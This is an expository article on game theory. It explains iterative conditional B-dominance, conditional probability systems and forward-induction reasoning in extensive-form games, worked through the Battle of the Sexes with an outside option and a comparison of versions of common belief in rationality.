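# Common belief in rationality and iterative conditional B-dominance (ICBD) in extensive-form games

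## Games in stages, dominance and belief in rationality: the background

Iterative conditional B-dominance (ICBD) is a procedure in game theory for working out what rational players might do in a game that unfolds in stages. It requires knowing only how each player ranks the possible endings of the game, not how much risk each would accept to reach a better one. In each round, ICBD deletes every plan of action that a player could not justify at some point in the game, and it stops when a round deletes nothing. The economist Pierfrancesco Guarino introduced the procedure in *Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction* (2023).

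The deletions rest on an assumption about what the players believe about each other. Under common belief in rationality, every player believes that the others are rational, believes that the others believe this of everyone else, and so on without end. For games in which all players move once and simultaneously, game theorists have known since the 1980s which strategies rational players with these beliefs can choose. Games with stages are more complicated because players observe each other's moves and may be surprised by them.

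### The tree, the plans and the outcomes

An extensive-form game, also called a dynamic or sequential game, is a tree of moves together with what each player knows at each move. Guarino's smallest example has two players, Ann and Bob. Ann moves first and chooses either Out, which ends the game, or In. If she chooses In, Bob sees her choice, and the two then move simultaneously. Ann picks T or D, Bob picks L or R, and the game ends.

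A history is a sequence of moves from the start of the game, and a terminal history, or outcome, is one after which nobody moves again. This tree has five outcomes. Out leads to z1, and the four combinations after In lead to z2 (T and L), z3 (T and R), z4 (D and L) and z5 (D and R).

An information set consists of all the histories that a player cannot tell apart when it is their turn to move. For example, we can represent the simultaneous moves in the second stage by drawing Ann's move first and Bob's second. Bob must then choose without knowing whether the history so far is "In, T" or "In, D", so those two histories form a single information set. (Guarino's notation instead lets both players act at the one history "In", which is equivalent.) Throughout, players have perfect recall, meaning they never forget what they knew or did.

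A complete plan for Ann would name a choice at both of her information sets, which gives four plans: Out and T, Out and D, In and T, In and D. The first two differ only in what Ann would do after In, which both rule out, so they lead to the same outcome whatever Bob does. Guarino therefore merges such plans and uses "strategy" for what other authors call a reduced strategy, a plan that names a choice at every information set the plan itself does not rule out. Ann has three strategies, O, IT and ID, and Bob has two, L and R.

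Listing every combination of strategies with its outcome gives the strategic form of the game:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **O** | z1 | z1 |
| **IT** | z2 | z3 |
| **ID** | z4 | z5 |

The table does not show that Bob learns of In before he chooses, and a large part of the theory depends on whether this omission matters. The outcome z1 fills the whole top row, which shows that two different pairs of strategies can give the same outcome. Two methods of solving a game may therefore give different plans for the players but the same outcome.

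### Rankings and risk

Suppose that Ann likes z2 best, then z1, then z5, and likes z3 and z4 least, and equally. This preference is ordinal, meaning that it only ranks the outcomes, so any numbers that preserve the ranking represent it. For example, z2, z1, z5, z3 and z4 can be assigned 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 or 10, 2, 1, 0, 0.

The two lists rank the outcomes in the same order, so they lead to the same choices when Ann chooses between certainties. They can lead to different choices when she has to gamble. If Ann believes that Bob will play L with probability p, then on the first list IT is worth 3p on average and O is worth 2, so she goes in only if p is at least 2/3. On the second list IT is worth 10p on average, so a probability of 1/5 is enough. When p is strictly between 1/5 and 2/3, she therefore goes in on the second list but not on the first.

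A cardinal preference is represented by a utility function over outcomes, often called a Bernoulli utility function, whose expected value determines choice under uncertainty. This function is fixed except for its unit and zero point. With an ordinal utility function, by contrast, any transformation that preserves the order gives another function that represents the same preference.

Standard game theory makes the strong assumption that the utilities are known, including to all the players. The rules of a game determine who gets what at the end, but *Sequential Games*, the second part of a textbook from Bocconi University, points out that even outcomes in money don't determine the players' attitudes to risk, and that players may also care about other people's money. It is often much easier to find out how a player ranks the outcomes. For example, a voter prefers one candidate to another, and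 a firm would rather have the larger contract. An experimenter can measure risk attitudes separately by offering people lotteries, but Guarino doubts that this is enough, because what people reveal when they gamble against chance may not carry over to a game against another person. ICBD therefore starts from the rankings alone, and only the rankings have to be common knowledge among the players.

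### Three kinds of dominance

Game theorists judge whether a strategy is indefensible by comparing it with an alternative against everything the opponent might do. In the tables below, the columns are Ann's strategies, the rows are Bob's, and the numbers are Ann's utilities.

A strategy *strictly dominates* another if it does better against every strategy of the opponent.

| Bob plays | a | b |
|---|---|---|
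| L | 3 | 2 |
| R | 1 | 0 |

Here a strictly dominates b, because a earns Ann more than b against each of Bob's choices. It does not matter that b against L earns more than a against R, because Ann does not control what Bob chooses. The comparison uses only the order of the payoffs, so a ranking is enough to make it.

A strategy can also lose to a *mixture*, meaning a random choice among other strategies, when none of them beats it alone.

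| Bob plays | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Neither a nor b dominates c, but tossing a fair coin between a and b does, because it yields 2 on average on either line, while c yields 1. Any mixture that plays a with a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 also dominates c. This comparison needs cardinal utilities, because if both 1s are replaced by 3s, the ranking stays the same but no mixture of a and b dominates c.

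*Weak dominance* asks for less: at least as good on every line, and better on at least one.

| Bob plays | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| L | 2 | 2 |
| R | 1 | 0 |

Suppose Ann's strategies a and b are equally good if her opponent plays L, but a is better if he plays R. Then a weakly dominates b. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy weakly dominates it. Although b is not admissible, a rational Ann might choose it if she is certain of L. She must prefer a only if she gives R some probability, however small. Deleting weakly dominated strategies therefore requires assuming that players are cautious as well as rational. Deleting strictly dominated strategies does not require this extra assumption. B-dominance, the notion used in ICBD, lies between strict dominance by a single strategy and weak dominance.

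### What common belief in rationality implies when everyone moves once

Here, a player is rational if their strategy is a best reply to some belief about what the others will do, meaning that no other strategy has a higher expected utility given that belief. The belief may be wrong. A strategy is rational in this sense exactly when it is not strictly dominated by any pure or mixed strategy.

If a mixture beats a strategy on every line, the strategy is not a best reply to any belief. A belief is a set of weights on the lines, and the mixture also beats the strategy on any weighted average of them, so some ingredient of the mixture must do so too. The converse takes a trick. Zoble (2025), in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations*, gives a short proof adapted from Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*. Suppose a strategy s of Ann's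 is not a best reply to any belief. In a second game, Ann wins the difference between what her choice earns and what s would have earned, and Bob loses the same amount. This game has an equilibrium, perhaps in mixtures. Ann's winnings in it are positive, because s would bring her zero and is not a best reply to Bob's mixture. Bob is already keeping her winnings as low as he can, so none of his strategies would lower them further. Ann's equilibrium mixture therefore beats s against every strategy of Bob's.

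We now add beliefs about rationality. In the next game, both players move once, at the same time, and the first number in each cell is Ann's utility.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **D** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

For Bob, L strictly dominates R. Ann has no dominated strategy, since D is a best reply whenever she assigns R a probability of at least 1/4. But if she believes that Bob is rational, she assigns R probability zero. U is then her only best reply, so D is strictly dominated once R is deleted. In a larger game, deleting D could make another of Bob's strategies dominated, and Bob will drop that strategy if he believes that Ann is rational and that she believes he is rational. Each further round of deletion relies on one more layer of belief.

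In finite games, the strategies compatible with rationality and common belief in rationality are exactly those that survive the iterated deletion of strictly dominated strategies. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, credit this result to Brandenburger and Dekel in 1987 and to Tan and Werlang in 1988, and Zoble calls it the fundamental theorem of the field. "Belief" means probability one, and a belief can be false, so common belief in rationality restricts only what players think. Restricting what they do also requires the assumption that they are rational. The theorem also assumes that nothing else constrains the players' beliefs. If they share a further belief, for example about who gives way by custom, they may use only some of the surviving strategies.

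Common belief in rationality serves as a benchmark and is not meant to describe real people. Dekel and Siniscalchi compare it with perfect competition, which is also useful without being descriptively accurate.

### Surprises, and beliefs at every point

In a one-shot game, a player acts on a belief before seeing any evidence for or against it. But in the tree with Out and In, suppose Bob is initially certain that Ann will choose Out, and she chooses In. Bob must now pick L or R, and his initial belief can't guide him because the probability it gives to T conditional on In is zero divided by zero.

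Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, observe that ordinary expected utility theory ranks all acts equally after an event to which a person gave probability zero, because every consequence has a weight of zero. They find it too restrictive to avoid this problem by requiring players to give every possibility some positive probability from the outset, because that rules out the certainty about an opponent's choice that some equilibria require.

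The usual remedy is to equip each player with a belief for every information set. A conditional probability system (CPS) is a family of such beliefs about the opponents' strategies, tied together by three requirements. At an information set h, the player gives probability one to the set of opponents' strategies that allow h to be reached; write S(h) for that set. The belief at h obeys the ordinary laws of probability. And beliefs at different points fit together by the chain rule. If h′ comes after h, and E is some set of strategies within S(h′), then

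μ(E | S(h)) = μ(E | S(h′)) × μ(S(h′) | S(h)).

The probability of E at the earlier point equals the probability of E at the later point multiplied by the probability, at the earlier point, of reaching the later one. When this last probability is positive, dividing by it gives Bayes' rule.

Suppose that at the start of the game, although he has no move there, Bob assigns probability 0.6 to O, 0.3 to IT and 0.1 to ID. He then sees In, which rules out O. IT and ID had a total probability of 0.4, so he now assigns 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 to IT and 0.25 to ID. The chain rule holds because 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3.

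Now suppose Bob initially assigns probability one to O. When he sees In, the chain rule for IT becomes 0 = x × 0, where x is his new probability for IT. Every x between 0 and 1 satisfies it. Bob must drop O, since Ann did not play it, but the chain rule does not determine whether he now expects T or D. *Sequential Games* describes beliefs formed after a complete surprise as "brand new". In a longer game, Bob would update this new belief by the chain rule until the next surprise.

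The chain rule affects which strategies a player can end up carrying out. Battigalli (1997), in *On Rationalizability in Extensive Games*, uses a closely related condition, that a player keeps a conjecture until play falsifies it. A player who broke this condition could change plans midway for no good reason and end up carrying out a strategy that was strictly dominated from the start.

### Rational at every point

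A CPS allows rationality to be defined over the whole course of a game. A strategy is sequentially rational if there is one CPS such that, at every information set the strategy allows, the strategy maximises expected utility against the belief held there. When only rankings are known, Guarino widens the definition to require only that the strategy be a maximiser for some CPS and some utility function consistent with the player's ranking. The same CPS and utility function must apply at all the information sets, so a player's attitude to risk cannot change between moves.

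With the utilities 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 from before and a probability of 0.8 on L, Ann's strategy IT has an expected utility of 2.4 at the start, against 2 for O and 0.2 for ID. After In, she has learned nothing about Bob, so her belief is the same and T still has an expected utility of 2.4, against 0.2 for D. IT is therefore sequentially rational. For O, we need to check only the first information set, since O rules out the second.

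Sequential rationality matters most where a player expects never to move. Suppose Bob prefers z2 to z3 and z4 to z5, so that L is better for him than R whatever Ann does after In. If he is certain of Out, he expects both L and R to lead to z1, so a test of his plan at the start does not rule out R. Sequential rationality does, because it requires his plan to be optimal once In has happened, and at that point R is worse than L under any belief.

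Authors differ on where a plan must be optimal. Kreps and Wilson, who set out sequential rationality in 1982, required optimality even at points that the plan itself excludes. The weaker version, which goes back to a 1992 paper by Reny, drops this requirement and fits reduced strategies. Battigalli and Guarino both adopt it.

### Where the procedure comes from

ICBD builds on two lines of earlier work. One extended the idea of rational play from one-shot games to games with stages, and the other extended it from cases where players' utilities are known to cases where only their rankings of outcomes are known.

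Both lines begin in July 1984, when Pearce's article and Bernheim's *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* (1984) appeared in the same issue of *Econometrica* and proposed the same concept, rationalizability. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best reply to a belief about strategies that are themselves best replies to such beliefs, and so on. Pearce also defined a version for games in stages, which Battigalli and later authors called extensive-form rationalizability and which is now often called strong rationalizability. It is based on the idea that players should try to explain the moves they have seen as those of rational opponents for as long as possible, and predict the next moves accordingly. Game theorists call this reasoning forward induction.

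The version for stages caught on slowly. Battigalli's explanation was that Pearce's definition was hard to understand and awkward to use in proofs, and that critics such as Reny and Basu thought it incoherent. Many games have information sets that no rationalizable strategy reaches, yet the definition has players there explain what they see by their opponents' rationality. In response, Battigalli restated the concept as a hierarchy of increasingly strong hypotheses about the opponents. At every information set, the player holds the strongest hypothesis that the evidence still permits, and falls back on a weaker one when play refutes it. He proved that this yields the same strategies as Pearce's deletions in every round. It also greatly weakens the charge of incoherence, because the theory has to be common belief only at the beginning of the game and may break down later.

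A year later Shimoji and Watson (1998), in *Conditional dominance, rationalizability, and game forms*, proved that one can find the strongly rationalizable strategies without handling beliefs. In each round, one deletes every strategy that some alternative, possibly a mixture, strictly dominates at some information set. In practice this means crossing lines out of tables, which is much less work than searching through systems of beliefs. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002), in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, clarified exactly what the players must believe about each other for this procedure to give the right answer. They defined strong belief, a belief that a player keeps for as long as the evidence does not contradict it.

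All of this work took utilities as given. The other line of work began with *Pure Strategy Dominance* (Börgers 1993), which studied one-shot games in which only the players' rankings of outcomes are known. It identified a form of dominance that does not involve mixed strategies. A strategy is dominated in this sense exactly when no combination of a belief and a utility function consistent with the player's ranking makes it a best reply. The B in ICBD stands for Börgers.

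Guarino joined the two lines by putting Börgers' dominance in the place of strict dominance in the procedure of Shimoji and Watson:

| | Utilities known | Only rankings known |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone moves once** | iterated strict dominance | iterated B-dominance, after Börgers |
| **Moves in stages** | iterated conditional dominance, from Shimoji and Watson | ICBD, from Guarino |

Guarino grants that the results could look "hardly surprising" to anyone who knows the other three cells. The proofs are harder, though, because one utility function and one CPS have to justify a strategy at all its information sets together, whereas Börgers had to deal with only a single point of choice. *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* (2025) continues the older line of work with a cautious concept related to strong rationalizability.

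## The Battle of the Sexes with an outside option: how ICBD runs

Adding Bob's preferences to the tree with Out and In gives the well-known Battle of the Sexes with an outside option. Ann's ranking is unchanged. Bob likes z5 best, then z1, then z2, and like Ann he puts z3 and z4 last. In each cell of the table, the first number represents Ann's ranking and the second Bob's.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
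| **O** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **IT** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **ID** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

The two lower rows are the Battle of the Sexes, a textbook game about a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. T and L take them both to Ann's favourite place, D and R take them both to Bob's, and the other two combinations leave each of them alone. The top row, Out, is Ann's outside option. If she chooses it, they don't play the Battle of the Sexes, and both get their second-best outcome.

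Without the outside option, common belief in rationality would not rule out any strategy, because T is best for Ann if Bob plays L and D is best if he plays R, while L is best for Bob if Ann plays T and R is best if she plays D. With the option, ICBD leaves one strategy for each player, IT for Ann and L for Bob, even though Ann never uses the option.

### B-dominance

A *restriction* R is what remains of a game after some deletions. It consists of a nonempty set of strategies for each player, with all their combinations. Rᵢ denotes the remaining strategies of player i, and R₋ᵢ denotes those of the opponents.

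A strategy s in Rᵢ is *B-dominated* with respect to R if, for every nonempty subset Q of R₋ᵢ, some strategy in Rᵢ weakly dominates s against the opponents' strategies in Q. The dominating strategy must be one that still remains, but it can differ for each Q. Börgers, who published the idea, called it dominance.

Each subset Q represents a possible belief, in which the player is sure that the opponent will choose from Q and considers every strategy in Q possible. A player with this belief will not choose a strategy that is weakly dominated on Q. A B-dominated strategy is weakly dominated on every possible Q, so a player will not choose it under any of these beliefs.

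If a single strategy strictly dominates s, then s is B-dominated, because the same strategy also does better on every subset. If s is B-dominated, then it is weakly dominated, because one of the subsets is R₋ᵢ itself. Neither converse holds. The next table again has Ann's strategies in the columns.

| Bob plays | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 2 | 1 |

No single strategy strictly dominates c, since a only ties with c against R and b does worse than c against L. But c is still B-dominated. If Ann considers L possible, whether or not she also considers R possible, a weakly dominates c, and if she is sure of R, b does strictly better than c.

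The earlier table illustrates the other gap. Strategies a and b both give Ann 2 against L, but against R, a gives her 1 and b gives her 0. So a weakly dominates b, but b is not B-dominated, because nothing does better than b when Q contains only L.

The number of subsets grows fast with the number of columns or rows, but we can avoid checking each one. We start with all the opponents' remaining strategies. If some strategy weakly dominates s there, we cross out the lines on which it does strictly better, since s is weakly dominated on any Q containing one of those lines. We then repeat the test on the lines that are left. If we can cross out every line, s is B-dominated. Otherwise, the remaining lines form a Q on which s is not weakly dominated. For c in the table, a removes L and b then removes R. For b in the other table, a removes R and nothing removes L.

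### Cutting the table down at an information set

B-dominance by itself ignores the order of moves. Guarino accounts for this order by applying the test separately at each information set, to the part of the table that is still relevant there.

For an information set h of player i, let Rᵢ(h) be the strategies in Rᵢ that allow h, and R₋ᵢ(h) the opponents' remaining strategies that allow it. (In this notation, the set S(h) in the definition of a CPS is S₋ᵢ(h).) Before any strategies are eliminated, the combinations of the two sets form what Guarino calls the player's *conditional problem* at h. Ann has two conditional problems, the whole table at the start and the two lower rows after In. Bob has only one, which is also the two lower rows. It excludes the row for O because Ann has already gone in when Bob chooses.

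A strategy s in Rᵢ is *conditionally B-dominated* with respect to R if player i has at least one information set h such that s and some strategy in R₋ᵢ both allow h, and s is B-dominated with respect to Rᵢ(h) × R₋ᵢ(h).

The operator U removes all such strategies at once:

Uᵢ(R) = { s in Rᵢ : at every information set h of player i that s allows, if R₋ᵢ(h) is nonempty, then s is not B-dominated with respect to Rᵢ(h) × R₋ᵢ(h) },

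and U(R) is the restriction made up of the sets Uᵢ(R) for all players. ICBD applies U again and again, starting from the full set of strategy combinations S:

- U⁰ = S.
- Uⁿ = U(Uⁿ⁻¹) for every n ≥ 1.
- U^∞, the set of combinations that survive, is the intersection of all the Uⁿ.

The procedure would break down without the condition that R₋ᵢ(h) be nonempty. If Out were worth 4 to Ann, more than anything she can get by going in, O would strictly dominate both IT and ID, and only O would be left for her after one round. None of her surviving strategies would then reach Bob's information set. Without the condition, B-dominance would hold trivially for both L and R, because the empty set has no nonempty subsets, and Bob would lose all his strategies. With the condition, strategies are not tested at an information set that no surviving combination reaches, so Bob keeps both. Strategies deleted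 by tests at an information set while it was still reachable stay deleted. *The order independence of iterated dominance in extensive games* (Chen and Micali, 2013) builds the same requirement into conditional dominance with known utilities.

### The three rounds

Back in the original game, where Out is worth 2 to Ann, the procedure runs as follows.

| After round | Ann's strategies | Bob's strategies | Deleted in this round |
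|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | O, IT, ID | L, R | |
| 1 | O, IT | L, R | ID, at the start |
| 2 | O, IT | L | R, after In |
| 3 | IT | L | O, at the start |

Round 1 eliminates ID because O strictly dominates it at the start of the game, where O gives Ann 2 and ID gives her 0 or 1. Her other two strategies survive, because O is her best choice against R and IT is her best choice against L. In the conditional problem after In, Ann has no dominated strategy, since ID is best against R. ID is eliminated only because she could have stayed out. Bob keeps both strategies, since L is best for him against T and R is best against D.

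A rational Ann will not give up her second-best outcome for a plan that can bring her at most her third-best, whatever she believes about Bob.

**Round 2.** IT is Ann's only remaining strategy that reaches Bob's information set. Against IT, L gives Bob 1 and R gives him 0, so ICBD eliminates R. It eliminates none of Ann's strategies in this round, because Bob still had both of his strategies when the round began.

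This deletion rests on forward induction. Bob sees that Ann has gone in, which is rational only if she plans to play T. He therefore expects T and plays L, although he would much rather have ended up at z5. Kohlberg and Mertens put this argument as a speech in a 1986 article, which Guarino quotes as an epigraph. The player who has entered says "I had the opportunity to get 2 for sure", adds that they came in anyway, and tells the other player to think carefully before choosing. Ann does not have to make the speech, since her move gives Bob the same information.

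**Round 3.** Bob has only L left. Going in and playing T now gives Ann 3, while staying out gives her 2, so ICBD deletes O. Ann has worked out how Bob will interpret her entry and takes advantage of it. A fourth round would delete nothing, and the outcome is z2.

*Context-Dependent Forward Induction Reasoning* (Battigalli and Friedenberg, 2012) goes through the same argument with the roles exchanged, so that Bob has the outside option. It points out that the argument must show both that one way of entering is irrational and that some belief makes the other way rational. Without such a belief, the player who observes the entry has no rational explanation for it. In Ann's case, certainty of L is such a belief, because it makes IT her best plan. In the variant where Out is worth 4, no belief makes entering rational for Ann, so Bob learns nothing useful from seeing her enter.

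Round 2 also shows that, in this game, it matters that the strategic form hides what Bob knows when he chooses. If we applied B-dominance to the full table, without cutting it down to reflect that knowledge, ID would still be eliminated in the first round, but R would survive because nothing dominates it when Q contains only O. The procedure would stop with O and IT for Ann and both strategies for Bob, leaving three possible outcomes.

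These deletions depend on only a few of the players' preferences. Ann must prefer z2 to z1, and z1 to both z4 and z5, and Bob must prefer z2 to z3. Bob's view of Out doesn't matter, and neither does how strongly either player prefers one outcome to another. If z2 were worth 2.01 to Ann instead of 3, then as an expected-utility maximiser she would need to be more than 99% sure of L before going in. Under ICBD she still goes in, because by the third round she is certain of L. The prediction therefore needs no information about her attitude to risk, but it does require her to be certain how Bob will reason.

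In all three deletions, a single strategy strictly dominates the deleted one. B-dominance can also delete strategies that no single strategy strictly dominates, but this game does not use that. Its result comes entirely from testing strategies at the information sets.

### Why some strategy always survives

In a finite game, ICBD always leaves each player at least one strategy, and the proof shows how to find one. This matters because a procedure that deleted every strategy of some player would be useless as a prediction.

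In any finite game, a player Ann can rank the combinations of strategies her opponents could play by how many rounds they survive, with the longest-surviving first and a fixed order among ties. Suppose that at each of her information sets she is certain of the highest-ranked combination that allows play to reach it. She then changes her mind only when a move rules out the combination she believes in, because until then it remains the highest-ranked of those still possible.

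We can construct a strategy s for Ann that starts with a best reply to her first belief and follows it until a move refutes that belief. It then follows a best reply to her new belief, and so on. The later switches don't make the earlier choices worse, because they happen only at points that the combination she believed in earlier never reaches. So at every information set that s allows, no strategy available there does better than s against the combination Ann believes in at that point.

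This s survives every round. Suppose it has survived k rounds, and consider an information set h that it allows. If none of the opponents' combinations that survived k rounds allows h, there is no test at h. If some do, the combination Ann is certain of at h must be one of them, since it is the highest on the list among those that allow h. Let Q contain just this combination. Nothing beats s against it, so nothing weakly dominates s on Q, and s is not B-dominated at h. Therefore s survives round k + 1. The same construction works for every player.

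In the outside-option game, Bob's list starts with IT, which is never deleted, then O, which survives two rounds, and then ID, which survives none. At his information set he is certain that Ann plays IT, so his best reply is L. Ann's list starts with L, so her best reply is IT. The construction therefore gives (IT, L), the pair that survives deletion.

The procedure must stop, because every round before the end removes at least one strategy and each player keeps at least one. Ann and Bob have five strategies between them and must keep at least two, so at most three rounds can delete anything, and all three are needed here.

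Guarino derives the result from a broader lemma that U leaves something in every restriction, even one the procedure could not have produced. A small game from Chen and Micali shows that this lemma is too strong. One player chooses a or b. A second player sees the choice and answers a with c or d, and b with e or f. The second player gets 2 from c, 1 from d, 0 from e and 3 from f. Take the restriction in which the first player has both moves but the second has only two plans left, ce (c after a, e after b) and df (d after a, f after b). The second player does better with ce than df after a, but worse after b. Each plan is therefore conditionally B-dominated, so U deletes both and leaves the second player with none.

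The problem arises because this restriction excludes cf, which combines the better halves of the two plans. The full game includes cf, and ICBD can never delete it because it is best at both points. The two bad plans still eliminate each other there, but this is harmless because cf remains. Since ICBD always starts from the full game, Guarino's conclusion about the procedure still holds, and only the lemma needs to be narrowed.

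### The same sets from beliefs

Guarino pairs ICBD with a second procedure, *ordinal strong rationalizability*, which is stated in terms of what players believe. It too starts from all strategies. In each round, a player keeps a surviving strategy s if there is a utility function that agrees with the player's ranking, and a CPS, such that:

- at every information set that some surviving strategies of the opponents allow, the CPS gives those strategies probability one;
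- at every such information set that s allows, s maximises expected utility among the player's own surviving strategies that allow it.

In the outside-option game, Bob can justify R in the first round by believing, after In, that Ann will play D. In the second round he can no longer believe this, because ID has been deleted and IT, which also has Ann choose In, remains. He must then give IT probability one, and R is not optimal for him under any utility function that respects his ranking. The other two deletions also occur in the same rounds as before.

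Guarino proves that in every finite game the two procedures leave exactly the same strategies after each round. One direction of the proof is short. Suppose s is B-dominated at h, and take any belief the player might hold there. Let Q be the set of opponents' strategies to which this belief gives positive probability. Since s is B-dominated at h, some strategy weakly dominates it on Q. That strategy never does worse than s on Q and does better in at least one case that the player thinks possible, so its expected utility is higher whatever utility numbers represent the player's ranking of outcomes. Hence no belief at h can justify s.

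The other half is harder, partly because the beliefs that justify s at different information sets might violate the chain rule. The same problem arises when utilities are known. *Conditional Dominance in Games with Unawareness* (Schipper, 2011) solves it for that case, in a wider class of games whose players may be unaware of some moves.

Schipper first allows a player's beliefs at different information sets to be unrelated, and shows that the tables and the beliefs then give the same strategies in each round. If no surviving strategy of the opponents reaches an information set, the player keeps the belief there that justified the strategy s one round earlier. A surprised player therefore falls back on a weaker hypothesis, which corresponds to the rule that ICBD imposes no new test at such an information set.

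The second step revises the beliefs, working from the beginning of the game towards the end. Wherever the belief at an earlier point gave positive probability to reaching the present one, Schipper replaces the present belief with the Bayesian update of the earlier one. Where the player is completely surprised, the separate belief stays. The strategy s remains optimal after each replacement, because any change of plan from the present point onwards that raised expected utility under the updated belief would also have raised it under the earlier belief, where s was optimal. The argument works for any fixed utility function. Requiring beliefs to satisfy the chain rule therefore excludes no strategies, and a player can test whether a strategy is defensible one information set at a time.

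## What the players must believe in the outside-option game

ICBD leaves Ann with IT and Bob with L because Bob takes Ann's entry as a sign that she will play T. But Bob might be certain that Ann is rational when the game begins and change his mind when she enters. In a game with stages, "common belief in rationality" is therefore incomplete until we specify when the players hold the belief. Two well-known versions of the assumption leave four strategy pairs in the outside-option game, with {O, IT} for Ann and {L, R} for Bob. A third, common strong belief in rationality, leaves only (IT, L).

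### Types

Whether a strategy is rational depends on the beliefs of the player who uses it, so a belief about Ann's rationality is partly a belief about her beliefs. Her beliefs in turn include beliefs about Bob's beliefs, and so on. Game theorists avoid writing out this endless list by giving each player a set of *types*, an idea of John Harsanyi's. A type specifies joint beliefs about the opponents' strategies and types, from which the whole list can be recovered.

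A *type structure* consists of, for each player i, a set Tᵢ of types and a function βᵢ that assigns each type a CPS over S₋ᵢ × T₋ᵢ, the combinations of the opponents' strategies and types. At an information set h, the player conditions on S₋ᵢ(h) × T₋ᵢ, because an observed move rules out strategies but does not by itself rule out any type. A state of the world specifies one strategy and one type for every player.

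The following structure for the outside-option game is a reduced version of an example from Battigalli and Siniscalchi. Every belief in it is a certainty, which keeps the structure small.

| Type | Certain at the start | Certain after In |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's a₁ | Bob plays R and is b₁ | Bob plays R and is b₁ |
| Ann's a₂ | Bob plays L and is b₂ | Bob plays L and is b₂ |
| Bob's b₁ | Ann plays O and is a₁ | Ann plays ID and is a₁ |
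| Bob's b₂ | Ann plays IT and is a₂ | Ann plays IT and is a₂ |

If Ann is type a₁, she is certain that Bob will play R. She is also certain that he is type b₁, who initially expects her to stay out and is certain that she expects R. The same reasoning gives their beliefs at every higher order. Type b₁ obeys the chain rule even though his belief about Ann's strategy changes, because he initially gave In probability zero.

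A type specifies a player's beliefs but not their strategy, so any strategy can be paired with any type. The pair (sᵢ, tᵢ) is *rational* if sᵢ is sequentially rational given what tᵢ believes about the opponents' strategies. Let RATᵢ be the set of rational pairs for player i, and RAT the event that every player is rational. With the utilities used so far, the rational pairs in this structure are (O, a₁), (IT, a₂), (R, b₁) and (L, b₂). ID is not rational for any type in any structure, because O strictly dominates it.

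A type structure is *belief-complete* if, for every player, every possible CPS over the opponents' strategies and types is the belief of some type of that player. The small structure is far from belief-complete. For example, it has no type of Ann that assigns L probability one half. A belief-complete structure needs infinitely many types even for this game, and its existence is not obvious, because each new type gives the other player something new to have beliefs about.

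Battigalli and Siniscalchi (1999), in *Hierarchies of Conditional Beliefs and Interactive Epistemology in Dynamic Games*, constructed such a structure. They begin with all CPSs about strategies, then take all CPSs about strategies and the other player's first-level beliefs, and continue level by level. They keep only the infinite lists that are coherent, meaning that each level agrees with the one below it on everything that both cover. They also require players to be certain of each other's coherence at every point of the game, certain that the others are certain of it, and so on. Unlike a belief about strategies, this certainty can never conflict with what players observe, because no move can show that a player's beliefs are incoherent. Each remaining list corresponds to exactly one CPS over strategies and remaining lists, and every such CPS corresponds to a list, so the lists can serve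 as the types of a belief-complete structure.

### Believing in rationality only at the start

The least demanding version is *initial common belief in rationality*, which Elchanan Ben-Porath analysed for games in which players move one at a time. It requires every player to be rational and common belief in rationality to hold at the start of the game, but it doesn't restrict what players believe about each other's rationality after an unexpected move.

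In the small structure, this assumption holds when Ann is (O, a₁) and Bob is (R, b₁). Both pairs are rational, and at the start each player is certain of the other's actual pair. The same is true when Ann is (IT, a₂) and Bob is (L, b₂). The assumption constrains each player's strategy and beliefs separately, so either of these pairs for Ann can occur with either pair for Bob, and all four combinations of O or IT with L or R are possible. If Ann plays IT and Bob plays R, she has wrongly expected L, he has wrongly expected Out, and both get their worst outcome.

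The pair (O, R) even corresponds to a standard equilibrium of the game. Ann stays out because she expects R, and planning R does not lower Bob's payoff as long as she stays out. If she did go in, D and R would be best replies to each other. Battigalli and Siniscalchi describe Bob's plan as an implicit threat, and the forward-induction argument is meant to show that the threat is not credible.

Bob's choice between L and R depends on p, the probability he gives to T after seeing In. His expected utility is p from L and 3(1 − p) from R, so R is optimal only if p is at most 3/4. At the start, Bob believes that Ann is rational and so gives ID probability zero. If he gave IT any positive probability, Bayes' rule would raise it to one after In, and he would play L. To play R, he must therefore be certain of Out at the start and, if Ann unexpectedly plays In, give D a probability of at least 1/4.

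The solution to the game depends on this belief after the surprise. Initial common belief in rationality allows the belief because it does not require Bob to keep thinking that Ann is rational.

### Believing in rationality from now on

Andrés Perea proposed a more demanding version, *common belief in future rationality*. *A doxastic behavioral characterization of generalized backward induction* (Bonanno, 2014) defines it to mean that players are rational and always believe in their opponents' present and future rationality. They also always believe that their opponents believe this about everyone else, and so on. They do not have to explain past moves as rational.

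Bob's type b₁ also meets this requirement. After In, he is certain that Ann is type a₁ and will play D. Type a₁ is certain that Bob will play R, so she expects 1 from D and 0 from T. D is therefore rational from that point on, although going in was a mistake. Bob can thus believe in Ann's present rationality, expect D and play R. The same four pairs of strategies remain possible.

The two versions can give different answers in other games. Suppose Ann had a third choice after In that was worse for her than T against both L and R. Initial common belief would let Bob expect this choice after the surprise, but common belief in future rationality would not.

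Perea also gave a procedure, described by Bonanno, for finding the strategies. It uses a separate table for each information set and deletes from each table the strategies that are strictly dominated at that information set or later in the game. In the outside-option game, it deletes ID from the table for the start, where O dominates it, but keeps ID in the table for the situation after In, where it is not dominated. ICBD instead deletes a strategy from the whole game if it is dominated at one information set. Bob can then no longer expect ID, even though only Ann's choice at the start was irrational.

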